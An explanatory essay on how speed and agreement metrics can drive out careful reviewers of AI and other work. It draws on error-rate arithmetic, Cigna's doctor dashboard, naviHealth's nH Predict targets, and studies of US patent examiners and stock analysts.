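### What a manager can learn from caught errors

Suppose two reviewers each check 200 AI outputs a month. The careful reviewer catches 90% of the errors and the quick one catches 30%. As the AI improves, both have fewer errors to catch.

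| Share of outputs with an error | Errors a month | Caught by the careful reviewer | Caught by the quick reviewer | Chance that the careful one catches nothing all year | Chance that the quick one catches nothing all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 18 | 6 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | Almost zero | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 12% | 49% |

At an error rate of 10%, a manager could tell the careful reviewer from the quick one within a month. At 1% it would take longer, but a year's record would nearly always be enough. At 0.1%, the careful reviewer catches about two errors a year on average, and the quick reviewer fewer than one. After a year, there is a 70% chance that the careful reviewer has caught more, an 18% chance of a tie, and an 11% chance that the quick reviewer is ahead. It would take more than four years for the careful reviewer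 to have a 95% chance of being ahead, and one of them may well have changed jobs by then.

The count is still some evidence of who is careful. If half of all reviewers are careful, only about one in five of those who caught nothing all year is careful. A manager who acted on such records would be right more often than not, but would also wrongly mark down about one careful reviewer in eight. These figures assume that the company records every catch and gives all reviewers equally difficult work. But a manager can easily see the difference in speed within a week.

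The careful reviewer's objections also look worse as the error rate falls. Suppose the reviewer wrongly objects to 4% of sound outputs, like the careful and skilled reviewer in the earlier example. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer makes 18 justified objections a month and about seven mistaken ones, and colleagues will learn to take an objection seriously. At 0.1%, the reviewer makes eight mistaken objections a month and one justified objection every five or six months, so only about one objection in 45 is right. Colleagues will probably come to see the reviewer as an obstacle, even though the reviewer's judgment hasn't changed.

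People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools among cluttered, overlapping objects, a task that resembles baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Later experiments by Wolfe's group with X-ray images of luggage suggested that rarity mainly made people less willing to report a target and hardly affected their ability to tell whether one was there. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that many of the misses disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, so part of the effect may come from answering "no" out of habit.

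These tasks took seconds and involved pictures, so the percentages may not carry over to someone who spends half an hour checking code. If the effect carries over, it affects careful people too. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors when they are common may catch fewer when they are rare, and would then be even harder to distinguish from a colleague who checks quickly.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that paying people to stay alert becomes more expensive as AI improves. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose careful checking takes the reviewer in the example extra effort worth $1,000 a month. The company pays a monthly bonus if no errors get through, and any that do are discovered within the month. When the AI's error rate is 1%, a careful reviewer lets no errors through in 82% of months and a quick one in 25%,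 so a bonus of about $1,740 makes the extra effort worthwhile. At 0.1%, the figures are 98% and 87%. Careful checking then raises the chance of a bonus by only 11 percentage points, so the bonus has to be about $9,000, and the company pays it almost every month.

The company could instead pay for each error caught. It would have to offer about $830 per error at a 1% error rate and about $8,300 at 0.1%, but the average monthly cost would be $1,500 either way. This seems much better, although at the lower rate the reviewer's pay would depend on the luck of finding one or two errors a year. An $8,300 prize would also give reviewers a strong reason to argue that harmless oddities were errors.

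### Whether rarer errors deserve less checking

A manager could reply that careful checking should earn less credit if the AI hardly ever makes mistakes, because checking is then less valuable. This is correct for some work, depending on how much harm each error does.

*Counting the Bandages* works out where checking stops paying. Let q be the share of outputs that contain an error, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes of damage if it escapes. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and finding one saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q is greater than

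q† = κ/(c − R).

With the paper's values for κ and R, five minutes and ten minutes, the threshold depends heavily on the damage:

| Damage from one escaped error | Error rate below which checking does not pay |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% |
| 10 hours | 0.85% |
| 100 hours | 0.083% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0083% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, the quick reviewer is right to approve work without careful checking if a mistake would take ten hours to fix. A company that rewards this speed is also right, and it would lose little if its careful reviewers left. The same quick review would be a mistake if each error took 100 hours to fix. A threshold measured in minutes is also a poor guide when an error leaves a patient without treatment.

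While the AI's error rate is above the threshold, the best amount of checking shrinks quickly as the AI improves. If a missed error wastes ten hours, a reviewer should spend about twelve minutes on each output when 10% contain an error, and less than one minute when 1% do. In both cases, a reviewer who follows this schedule misses errors in 0.85% of outputs. A better AI therefore makes the work faster, but doesn't reduce the share of outputs with missed errors until its own error rate drops below the threshold.

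The reply also assumes that people know the error rate, and underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. In the same ten-hour example, if more than 8.5% of outputs contain an error, underestimating the rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of checking per output but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the damage is included. Overestimating it tenfold loses only seven minutes.

*Counting the Bandages* tested part of this theory using a single language model as the reviewer. Its instructions stated the costs of checking and of missed errors. When the model knew the true error rate, it checked nearly everything or nearly nothing, and switched close to the point where the stated costs broke even. When the stated error rate was too low, it failed to check. These results suggest that an AI reviewer will act on the costs and error rate it is given, even when that rate is false. People may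 respond differently, because nobody tells them the exact costs and they have supervisors to please.

Finding out the true error rate takes careful checking. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of outputs contain an error, a company has to audit 352 of them and find no errors. If each escaped error wastes 100 hours, the threshold is a tenth as high, and the company has to audit about 3,600 outputs without finding an error. A careless auditor would find no errors whatever the true rate was. A company that wants to rely on the AI's accuracy therefore needs careful checkers, at least until it has measured that accuracy, and again whenever the model or the kind of work changes.

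*Flow-by-Flow* also points out that the total number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls, if the amount of work grows faster. This doesn't change the threshold at which checking is worthwhile, because if checking one change isn't worth the time, neither is checking thirty thousand. But *Flow-by-Flow* argues that where errors do severe harm, the absolute number of failures determines what people will tolerate. If a hospital can tolerate only one wrong dose a year, halving the error rate per prescription doesn't help if the number of prescriptions triples.

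Growth in volume can also hide the errors that get through, because an organization sees only the errors it catches. The hundred reviewers, for example, have 3,000 hours a week between them. In the first year they check 6,000 changes a week, which gives them half an hour for each, and 2% of the changes contain an error. If they catch 60% of the 120 errors, they stop 72 and let 48 through. Two years later the AI's error rate has fallen to 0.5%, but it produces 30,000 changes a week, which leaves six minutes for each. If the reviewers now catch only 20% of the 150 errors, they stop 30 and let 120 through. Their manager sees the number of errors caught each week fall from 72 to 30, and may well conclude that the AI has improved enough for the company to need fewer reviewers.

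## Throughput metrics and the slow reviewer

A company whose reviewers can't keep up will want to know how much work each of them completes. Counting becomes harmful when managers rank reviewers by the count and warn those at the bottom. A warned reviewer can speed up, resign, or carry on and risk dismissal. Speeding up is adaptation, while resignation and dismissal are selection. One warning can cause both, because reviewers who are willing to check less keep their jobs and those who refuse tend to resign or be dismissed.

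The best-documented examples come from American health insurance, where doctors and nurses decide all day whether a treatment is necessary.

### The dashboard at Cigna

Debby Day became a medical director at the insurer Cigna in November 2005. Nurses there could approve payment for a treatment, but many states require a doctor to make the final decision to deny it, so Day reviewed the cases that nurses wanted to deny or were unsure about. The recommendations she checked came from nurses, not from AI. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes what happened when she took longer on these cases than many of her colleagues.

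Before agreeing to a denial, Day read guidelines, medical studies and the patient's records. She said the nurses' files contained more and more mistakes in her later years at Cigna. In a request for a newborn's epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had entered the mother's name as the patient. Another nurse recommended refusing a neck ultrasound for a patient with a hip injury. Cigna had also refused a test for a patient with toenail fungus on the grounds that it was unnecessary for a sexually transmitted disease. A doctor could easily recognize any of these errors, but only by reading the file.

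Cigna compiled a monthly spreadsheet that let more than 70 medical directors compare their output. In early 2022 it listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorization (a decision, made before treatment, on whether to pay for it) and two to five minutes for most drug requests. Cigna said these were its doctors' average times, but Day and others understood them as maximums.

The spreadsheet also gave each doctor a percentage score. Rucker and Armstrong multiplied each doctor's cases by the minutes allotted to them and divided the total by the hours the doctor had worked. This matched the scores of 87% of the doctors, and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest. Cigna said that the formula might be inaccurate, but did not explain how. If the formula is right, a doctor who works 140 hours a month and spends them all on four-minute cases would score as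 follows:

| Minutes actually spent per case | Cases a month | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,800 | 133% |
| 4 | 2,100 | 100% |
| 6 | 1,400 | 67% |
| 8 | 1,050 | 50% |
| 12 | 700 | 33% |

The score does not depend on whether the decisions were right. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on a performance improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, and told her it could dismiss her if she failed. A score of 70% on four-minute cases allows an average of 5.7 minutes each. That leaves room to spend 20 minutes on one case in ten if the doctor clears the others in about four minutes each. But the doctor would have to know which case needed the 20 minutes, and a file that names the wrong body part can look routine.

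Disagreeing with the nurse also took more effort than agreeing. According to Day, a doctor who accepted a denial only had to paste in wording the nurse had prepared, a practice people at Cigna called "click and close". Another former medical director said that denying a request was far quicker than approving it. Cigna replied that "it would be far quicker to approve all claims", because a denial requires a deeper review, a letter and perhaps a call to the patient's doctor. Cigna is comparing a properly examined denial with an unexamined approval, while the former employees are comparing a denial accepted as it stood with an approval the doctor had to justify. If they are right about the prepared wording, a target for speed favours whatever the nurse recommended.

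Day had questioned the system since February 2019, when she asked her managers how they measured quality. Her boss answered that managers considered the number of cases a doctor handled when setting raises, bonuses and stock grants. When she appealed to human resources in December 2020, an employee replied that her supervisor appreciated her attention to detail, but that there were "metrics in place that he must hold everyone to". Day refused to change how she worked. She became depressed, took a leave that let her work part time for several months of 2021, and retired in the late spring of 2022. Cigna had threatened to dismiss her but never did, so its dismissal figures would not include her.

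Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee". It said that it forbade doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, had never heard of "click and close", and did not tie pay to denials or handle times. It said the dashboard was mainly for working out how many doctors it needed, though managers might discuss the figure with anyone whose output was far from their peers'. It also said it was reassessing the dashboard because it had caused "inadvertent confusion".

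The emails and the improvement plan are good evidence that Cigna held at least one doctor to a throughput target, but weaker evidence that Day was more careful than her colleagues. Day herself supplied the examples of errors she caught, and nobody has published what share of errors any Cigna doctor caught. She also wasn't the slowest, since a third of her peers had lower scores in January 2022 and a quarter did in February. The 70% she had to reach was only slightly below the median, so if Cigna had applied the same standard to everyone, it would have had to warn nearly half its medical directors.

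Cigna had once rewarded Day for careful work. Years earlier, she had noticed doctors prescribing a costly immune treatment to patients who didn't need it, and she wrote a policy on when Cigna should pay for it. By her account the policy saved millions of dollars, and Cigna gave her bonuses and stock options. Correcting a nurse's mistaken denial, by contrast, meant Cigna had to pay for care.

If a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum is accurate, some of Cigna's claim reviews went too fast for a careful doctor to do them, so the company hardly needed to filter anyone out. The two outlets reported that a computer program flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and that doctors then signed the denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about four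 years of full-time work at four minutes each. Cigna called it "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment.

### A target for agreeing with an algorithm

naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare insurance. It began doing so for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and the insurer's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Its staff worked with forecasts from a program called nH Predict, which estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, based on what happened to similar patients. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient and can approve more days. If the coordinator doubts that more days are necessary, a physician decides.

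In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on internal company documents. According to the excerpt in *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care*, the documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days that the algorithm projected. The summary of their series in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* adds that employees felt pressure to follow the forecasts almost exactly or face termination. The evidence for that threat is largely what former employees told the reporters. naviHealth told Ross and Herman that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves only as a guide for planning a patient's care.

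A margin of 1% is very small for one person's patients. In a 2019 case, nH Predict forecast a stay of 16.6 days, and 1% of that is four hours. For a coordinator with 20 such patients, the forecasts add up to 332 days and the margin is about three days. Suppose the forecasts are right on average but typically miss by five days either way. A coordinator who lets every patient stay exactly as long as necessary then has only a 12% chance of landing within the margin, while one who ends every stay on the forecast day will always do so. But across 10,000 patients the misses would nearly cancel out, and the careful coordinators as a group would almost certainly meet the target. A 1% target could therefore be a sensible test of whether the forecasts are right on average but a very bad way to judge a coordinator.

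A target for agreement with the AI filters out careful people more strongly than a target for speed. A careful reviewer can meet a speed target by getting quicker with practice or by finishing the work unpaid in the evening. Neither helps with an agreement target, because every correction counts against the reviewer unless a correction in the other direction happens to offset it. The penalty also grows with the number of errors, so careful reviewers look worst when checking matters most. If the forecast is badly wrong for one patient in five rather than one in fifty, a careful coordinator will depart from it ten times as often.

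*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare and two other insurers. It found that UnitedHealthcare initially refused 1.4% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. These figures concern admissions, whereas the 1% target concerned the length of stays. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. The staff relied on STAT's reporting for information about reviewers' performance goals and concluded only that insurers "may be pressuring human reviewers" to follow predictive technologies.

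Refusals could also rise because a tool improves the checking. When UnitedHealthcare tested a different automated model in 2021, reviewers worked faster and refused more requests. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original review had missed. The subcommittee's documents don't show whether that explanation was correct.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth Group in November 2023 in a case known as Lokken. According to The Hospitalist, their complaint alleges that the company tells employees to follow the forecasts strictly and disciplines those who don't. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

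UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies the central allegation, saying that only physicians refuse care and that they judge each patient individually by Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth had about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors at the time. The company argued that it shouldn't have to release the coordinators' performance metrics because coordinators cannot refuse care. This leaves open whether a coordinator under pressure would pass a case to a physician instead of approving more days.

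The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed about the metrics. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it evaluates, pays and disciplines its post-acute care coordinators, including medical directors who make care recommendations. The documents must go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealthcare used nH Predict, because the judge considered any change in incentives or discipline relevant to the case. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations are true. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the court later moved the deadline from 30 March to 29 April after UnitedHealth cited the difficulty of collecting nearly nine years of records. The court's *Scheduling Order* (1 September 2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to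 the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of all affected patients.

If these records become public, they could allow the first direct test of the filtering argument on people who work with an algorithm's output. Researchers could compare coordinators who often departed from the forecast with those who rarely did, and see who received warnings and who left. The test would be imperfect because a coordinator can depart from a forecast carelessly as well as carefully. UnitedHealth also says its personnel files leave out managers' notes and may not record why someone was dismissed.

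### Other reviewers under time pressure

The same filter could operate on the contract workers who rate AI models' answers, without anyone issuing a warning. Suppose the firm that hires them pays for ten minutes per rating and then cuts this to five. A rater who needs ten minutes to look up a medical claim now earns half as much per hour. She can guess, accept the lower pay or look for other work. Instead of dismissing her, the firm can send her fewer tasks. If it also scores raters by how often they agree with one another, her score drops whenever she finds an error that the others missed. Developers then train the next model on ratings from the people who remain.

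No one knows how often any of this happens. The Cigna and naviHealth cases show how a metric can put pressure on people who check, but reporters tend to hear about metrics from employees who have fallen out with the company. A careful doctor who comfortably met Cigna's times would have had no complaint to bring to them. Rucker and Armstrong don't report how many of the other medical directors received warnings, or whether those who left had made fewer mistakes than those who stayed. Many organizations count output. The US patent office sets production quotas for its examiners, and some companies track how much code their programmers produce. But the count filters people out only if it affects their pay, work or jobs.

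### The case for measuring speed

Patients also suffer when reviewers are slow. Cigna defended quick decisions by saying that prior authorization requests are often urgent. In a 2023 American Medical Association survey cited in the Senate report, 78% of physicians said prior authorization sometimes led patients to abandon treatment, and 24% said it had led to a serious adverse event for a patient in their care. Refusals and delays may each account for some of this harm.

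Even a small daily shortfall in reviews adds up. If an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day and its reviewers clear 950, then after 60 working days 3,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes more than three extra days. The delay also affects patients whose requests no reviewer would refuse. A reviewer who spends another half hour on one file may prevent a wrongful denial, but delays treatment for others.

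Hiring more reviewers would solve this, but it would cost money. ProPublica cites court testimony that a single medical director at the insurer Aetna can rule on 10,000 cases a year. That allows 12 minutes per case if the director works 2,000 hours a year and does nothing else. Giving each case 24 minutes would take twice as many doctors, and customers would eventually pay for them. An insurer also needs to know how long reviews take to decide how many doctors to hire, and Cigna says it used its dashboard for this purpose.

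Some reviewers are slow without being more careful. On a case allotted four minutes, a doctor who spends 12 minutes reading the file scores 33%, and so does one who spends four minutes on it and eight on something else. If Cigna stopped scoring speed, it would protect both. Telling them apart is harder when reviewers work from home, as Cigna's medical directors did after it closed its regional offices, because a manager can't see who is reading. Colleagues also have a legitimate complaint if they must take on the cases that an idle reviewer leaves.

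These are good reasons to measure speed, but not to judge a reviewer by speed alone. In 2022 the pharmacy chain Walgreens removed speed from its pharmacists' performance reviews, after some people alleged that measuring it could lead to dangerous mistakes. An employer that keeps measuring speed also needs to measure the quality of decisions, or it can't tell a careful reviewer from an idle one. Day and others asked Cigna how often appeals overturned its medical directors' decisions, but she said nobody would tell them. Even that figure would have missed most errors if Cigna's patients appealed as rarely as people in Medicare Advantage plans, who challenged fewer than one in ten refusals in 2022. It would also have missed mistaken approvals, which patients have no reason to appeal.

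## Promotion and what it rewards

An output figure like Cigna's can also influence who gets promoted. According to the filtering argument, this harms checking because it favors people who work quickly. But promotion can weaken checking even when a company promotes its most careful reviewers.

The bank can lose careful checking even when it promotes the right person. Suppose it promotes the woman who spent fifty minutes on the rounding change. If she becomes a senior reviewer and the bank expects senior reviewers to handle twice as many changes, she will have to check each one less thoroughly. If she becomes a manager, she will stop reviewing altogether.

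Promotion therefore affects checking by selecting who advances, changing how the promoted people work, and taking some of them away from checking. These effects can conflict. Suppose a company has ten reviewers, five careful ones who catch 80% of errors and five quick ones who catch 20%, for an average of 50%. If it makes a careful reviewer a manager, the remaining nine catch 47% on average, compared with 53% if it promotes a quick one. A company that promotes on merit can therefore end up with weaker reviewers, at least until the new manager improves how it hires and trains people.

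### How the US patent office counts work

The best evidence comes from the US patent office, where researchers have followed individual examiners through their promotions. The examiners check applications written by people and companies, so this is an analogy to checking AI output, not a direct test.

An examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent, which generally lets its owner stop others from using the invention for up to 20 years. The examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as the prior art, and judges whether the invention is new and would not have been obvious to a specialist. Because the office presumes that an application meets the requirements, an examiner must grant the patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it, and one who barely searches will therefore tend to approve.

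The patent office measures output in units called counts. The first written decision on an application earns 1.25 counts, and later decisions earn up to 0.5 each, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Searching the prior art earns no counts in itself, as Lemley and Sampat point out in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012). An examiner's target depends on the hours worked, the complexity of the technology and the examiner's grade on the General Schedule (GS), the federal pay scale.

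The U.S. patent office gives examiners at higher grades less time per application. Langinier and Lluis (2015), in *Departure and Promotion of U.S. Patent Examiners*, report that the office allowed 37.3 hours for a given application at GS-7, 27.5 hours at GS-12 and 20.4 hours at GS-14. For an examiner who spends 1,400 hours a year on such applications, the target is about 38 applications at GS-7 and 69 at GS-14. Some reduction makes sense, since experienced examiners work faster, but it is hard to tell whether the office cuts the time by more than their speed improves.

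### The same examiners before and after promotion

Frakes and Wasserman tested this in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014, published in a journal in 2017), using 1.4 million applications that about 9,000 examiners had decided by 2012. They compared each examiner's record at one grade with the same examiner's record at other grades. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technology group, so a promoted examiner should not get easier ones. As a check, they found that the share of applications from large organizations was virtually the same from GS-12 upward.

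The table shows their results alongside the hours the office allowed for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. The last column separates the effect of promotion from the effect of years in the job.

| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | The same, with years of experience separated out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
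| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Examiners granted 68% of applications overall, so even the smaller estimate is a large change. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if all examiners had as much time as those at GS-7, the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points.

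Examiners seem to have checked less after they were promoted, though they might also have granted more patents because they had become better at recognizing good inventions. Rejecting an invention as obvious usually takes more time than rejecting it on other grounds, because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Obviousness made up a smaller share of rejections after each promotion, and by GS-14 that share had fallen 4.4 points. Promoted examiners also supplied a smaller share of the prior art cited in the finished patents.

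It is harder to establish whether the extra patents were bad. As examiners rose through the grades, owners became less likely to pay to renew the patents those examiners granted, which suggests that the patents were worth less. But later patents cited those from GS-14 examiners about as often as those from GS-7 examiners. None of these measures shows how many patents were legally invalid, so the study does not give a catch rate.

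The timing suggests that lack of time is the cause. Examiners' grant rates jumped when they were promoted and then gradually fell. Among examiners who had spent nine years or more at GS-14, the grant rate was about seven percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. Written Description, a patent law blog whose writer was the paper's discussant at a conference, lists two other reasons why senior examiners might be lenient. They may have lost touch with their field, or they may have come to share the interests of people who want patents. Both problems should get worse with each year in the job, so neither explains why grant rates fall between promotions.

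Weaker supervision is a more serious alternative explanation. The last two promotions in the table also let examiners sign some or all of their decisions without a colleague's approval. However, grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same. Supervisors may still have checked less closely in practice. Frakes and Wasserman answer that an examiner who was simply shirking would have no particular reason to cut back most on obviousness rejections. This is persuasive but not conclusive, because an examiner who wants to do less work might well start with the most laborious part.

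The estimates also depend on people who stayed at a grade long enough to separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. People who were promoted fastest may differ, although their grant rates also fell over time after they reached GS-14.

Most important for the filtering argument, the same examiners became more lenient, so Frakes and Wasserman measured the adaptation term of the Price equation. They deliberately removed stable differences between people, so their results cannot show whether strict examiners were also leaving.

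### Whether strict examiners leave

Lemley and Sampat collected almost every original patent application from January 2001, nearly 10,000 in all, and looked up how long each of the 2,797 examiners had worked at the patent office.

The amount of prior art found for an application depended heavily on who examined it. The technology group alone explained 18% of the variation in how many earlier patents an examiner added to a granted patent. Including the examiner's identity raised this to 53%, after correcting for the large number of examiners. This supports the premise that some checkers search more than others, but it doesn't show that the difference lasts, because the data cover only one month's applications.

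Experienced patent examiners searched less and granted more applications. Examiners in their first two years at the office added about 6.5 earlier patents, and those with at least eight years added 1.7 fewer. The experienced group also granted roughly 11 percentage points more of their applications, and were 13 points more likely to grant a patent at the first decision, without rejecting anything in the application. Such a grant involves almost no negotiation, so this last difference is hard to explain by experienced examiners being quicker to see what needs correcting and negotiate a narrower patent.

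The European Patent Office had also judged some of these inventions. US examiners' grant rates did not differ significantly by experience for inventions it had patented, but for those it had refused, examiners with eight or more years of experience were about 12 percentage points more likely than newcomers to grant a patent. Lemley and Sampat are reluctant to treat the European decisions as correct, since critics call that office lax as well.

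If we assume for the sake of argument that Europe's decisions were correct, we can use the formulas for d′ and c to estimate roughly how newcomers and the most experienced examiners differed. Newcomers stopped about 46% of the applications that Europe had refused and 11% of those it had granted. The most experienced examiners stopped about 35% and 8%. Their ability to tell the two kinds apart, d′, was only slightly lower, at 1.0 compared with 1.1. But their c was 0.89 compared with 0.66, which means they wanted more evidence before they objected. This pattern would be expected if they could recognize a doubtful application but lacked the time to build a case against it. The gap in d′ could be larger, because the difference between 11% and 8% may be due to chance.

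Experienced examiners could also be more lenient as a group because stricter ones had left. When Frakes and Wasserman compared different examiners, grant rates rose steadily with experience, as in Lemley and Sampat's data. But when they followed individual examiners over time, the rates rose for a few years and then fell. The two patterns could differ because strict examiners leave early, or because the office hired different kinds of people in different years.

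To test whether the examiners who left differed from those who stayed, Lemley and Sampat identified the roughly 20% who had left by the end of 2006. Compared with colleagues of similar experience who stayed, the leavers had granted almost the same share of applications and had not searched significantly more. They were also five percentage points more likely to grant a patent without any rejection, whereas the filtering argument predicts that they would be less likely to do so.

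The test cannot exclude a small effect. Allowing for chance, the leavers' grant rate could have been about three points lower than that of those who stayed. But only 27% of the newest examiners left, so losing them would have raised their group's grant rate by less than one of the 11 points to be explained. A more serious limitation is that people leave for different reasons. If some careful examiners left because they missed their targets, and some careless ones left for better-paid work, their effects on the average could cancel out.

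### Who becomes a supervisor

Langinier and Lluis followed 623 examiners who were granting patents on a single day in December 1995, and recorded who had left and who had become a supervisor or administrator by 2006. Supervisors each manage about 15 examiners and examine fewer applications themselves, so this kind of promotion takes people away from checking.

Langinier and Lluis measured how often the patents an examiner granted cited earlier patents granted by the same examiner. A high rate could mean that the examiner knows a narrow field well or rarely looks beyond familiar documents. They think it more likely reflects low effort, because the rate did not differ between technologies. Examiners with a high rate were more likely to leave and less likely to become supervisors.

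If that interpretation is right, the office was promoting its more diligent searchers and losing its less diligent ones. This contradicts the filtering argument's claim about who advances, although those promoted then searched less. The interpretation is uncertain because, for patents before 2001, nobody can tell whether the examiner or the applicant supplied a citation. Langinier and Lluis also had no record of refused applications, so they could not say whether strict or lenient examiners advanced.

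Langinier and Lluis also did not find that output clearly decided who became a supervisor. Examiners who granted more patents in computing were more likely to have been promoted at some point, but the number of patents granted did not predict how soon a promotion came. Langinier and Lluis conclude that the quota system does not seem to be related to these promotions. The quota may matter more for keeping a job than for becoming a supervisor.

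The people who left often had skills that others would pay for. About 44% of those who left after less than 15 years later appeared on the official list of patent attorneys and agents. People were more likely to make this move if they had dealt repeatedly with highly innovative firms or had granted patents that drew on a wide range of technologies. An organization can lose capable checkers because another employer values them, even if it treats careful and careless people alike.

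### Quotas and departures in 2025 and 2026

The patent office still rewards output more visibly than quality. For its 2025 audit, GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners. They said they could earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality. One said poor quality might bring criticism, but "if you don't meet [output] you are gone". Another called asking for extra time "a cardinal sin". Examiners in every group said they worked unpaid hours to meet their targets, and some used paid leave to catch up.

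The office checks quality, but its method can hardly identify a careless examiner. Supervisors should review at least two decisions per examiner each quarter, or about 6% of the total. For examiners at GS-12 and above, the office then divides the number of reviews that found a clear error by all the decisions the examiner issued, including those nobody reviewed. If an examiner issues 130 decisions a year and a supervisor reviews eight and finds a clear error in every one, the official error rate is 8/130, or about 6%. GAO confirmed that an examiner can pass with errors in every reviewed decision. Supervisors can also choose which decisions to review and leave some errors out of the evaluation.

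A careful examiner has little chance to stand out under this formula. An examiner who makes errors in half of all decisions would score about 3%, only three points worse than one who makes none, while the formula counts the full difference in their output.

The patent office increased examination time in 2019 and gave output and quality equal weight in its performance appraisals in 2021, but it has not evaluated whether the 2021 change helped. In its response to the audit, it called balancing quality, time and cost a "well-documented challenge", according to Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025). The office does have a backlog, and applicants who wait years for a decision are also poorly served.

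The pressure has since increased. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, found that the office now requires examiners to review more applications and has cut their training. The number of applications awaiting a first decision fell from 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, but the average wait for a final decision grew by 11% over the same period. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025, and was still 7.6% in August 2026. At the 2024 staffing level of about 8,900, that is a rise from roughly 260 departures a year to 680.

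The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the heavier workload could be contributing to the departures. This would fit the filtering argument if the examiners who left were those who refused to search less, but the attrition rate does not show whether they were. The office could find out by repeating Lemley and Sampat's comparison on its own records, which include the refused applications that outside researchers have often lacked.

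Examiners may soon be checking AI output as well. Graham (2026) reports in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* that the acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, expects AI agents to help shorten review to one year. Examiners already use AI to search the prior art, although in the office's 2023 surveys they complained that the tools lengthened their work. If the office cuts the hours per application because it expects agents to save time, examiners who check an agent's search carefully will be the first to run out of time.

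### Promotion for agreement and for accuracy

In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), the management researcher Ethan Burris used a field study and experiments to show that managers rated employees who challenged existing practices as worse performers than employees who spoke up in support of those practices. Managers also saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening, and were less willing to adopt their ideas.

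A reviewer who objects to an AI-built change risks the same reaction, especially if the manager wants to release it. The comparison is imperfect because Burris's challengers wanted to change how things were done, whereas finding faults is part of a reviewer's job. Burris also studied ratings, not promotions.

In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik tracked the forecasts and careers of roughly 12,000 stock analysts at about 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than their peers also did better. Optimism counted for more, and accuracy for less, when analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm was helping to sell.

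Brokerage firms earned money when clients bought shares, so an optimistic forecast was useful to them even if it was wrong. A company that profits from releasing AI-built products quickly has a similar reason to favour reviewers who approve. The case of the analysts may be the best evidence that employers can choose people for telling them what they want to hear, though making a forecast is different from approving work, and accuracy helped the analysts too.

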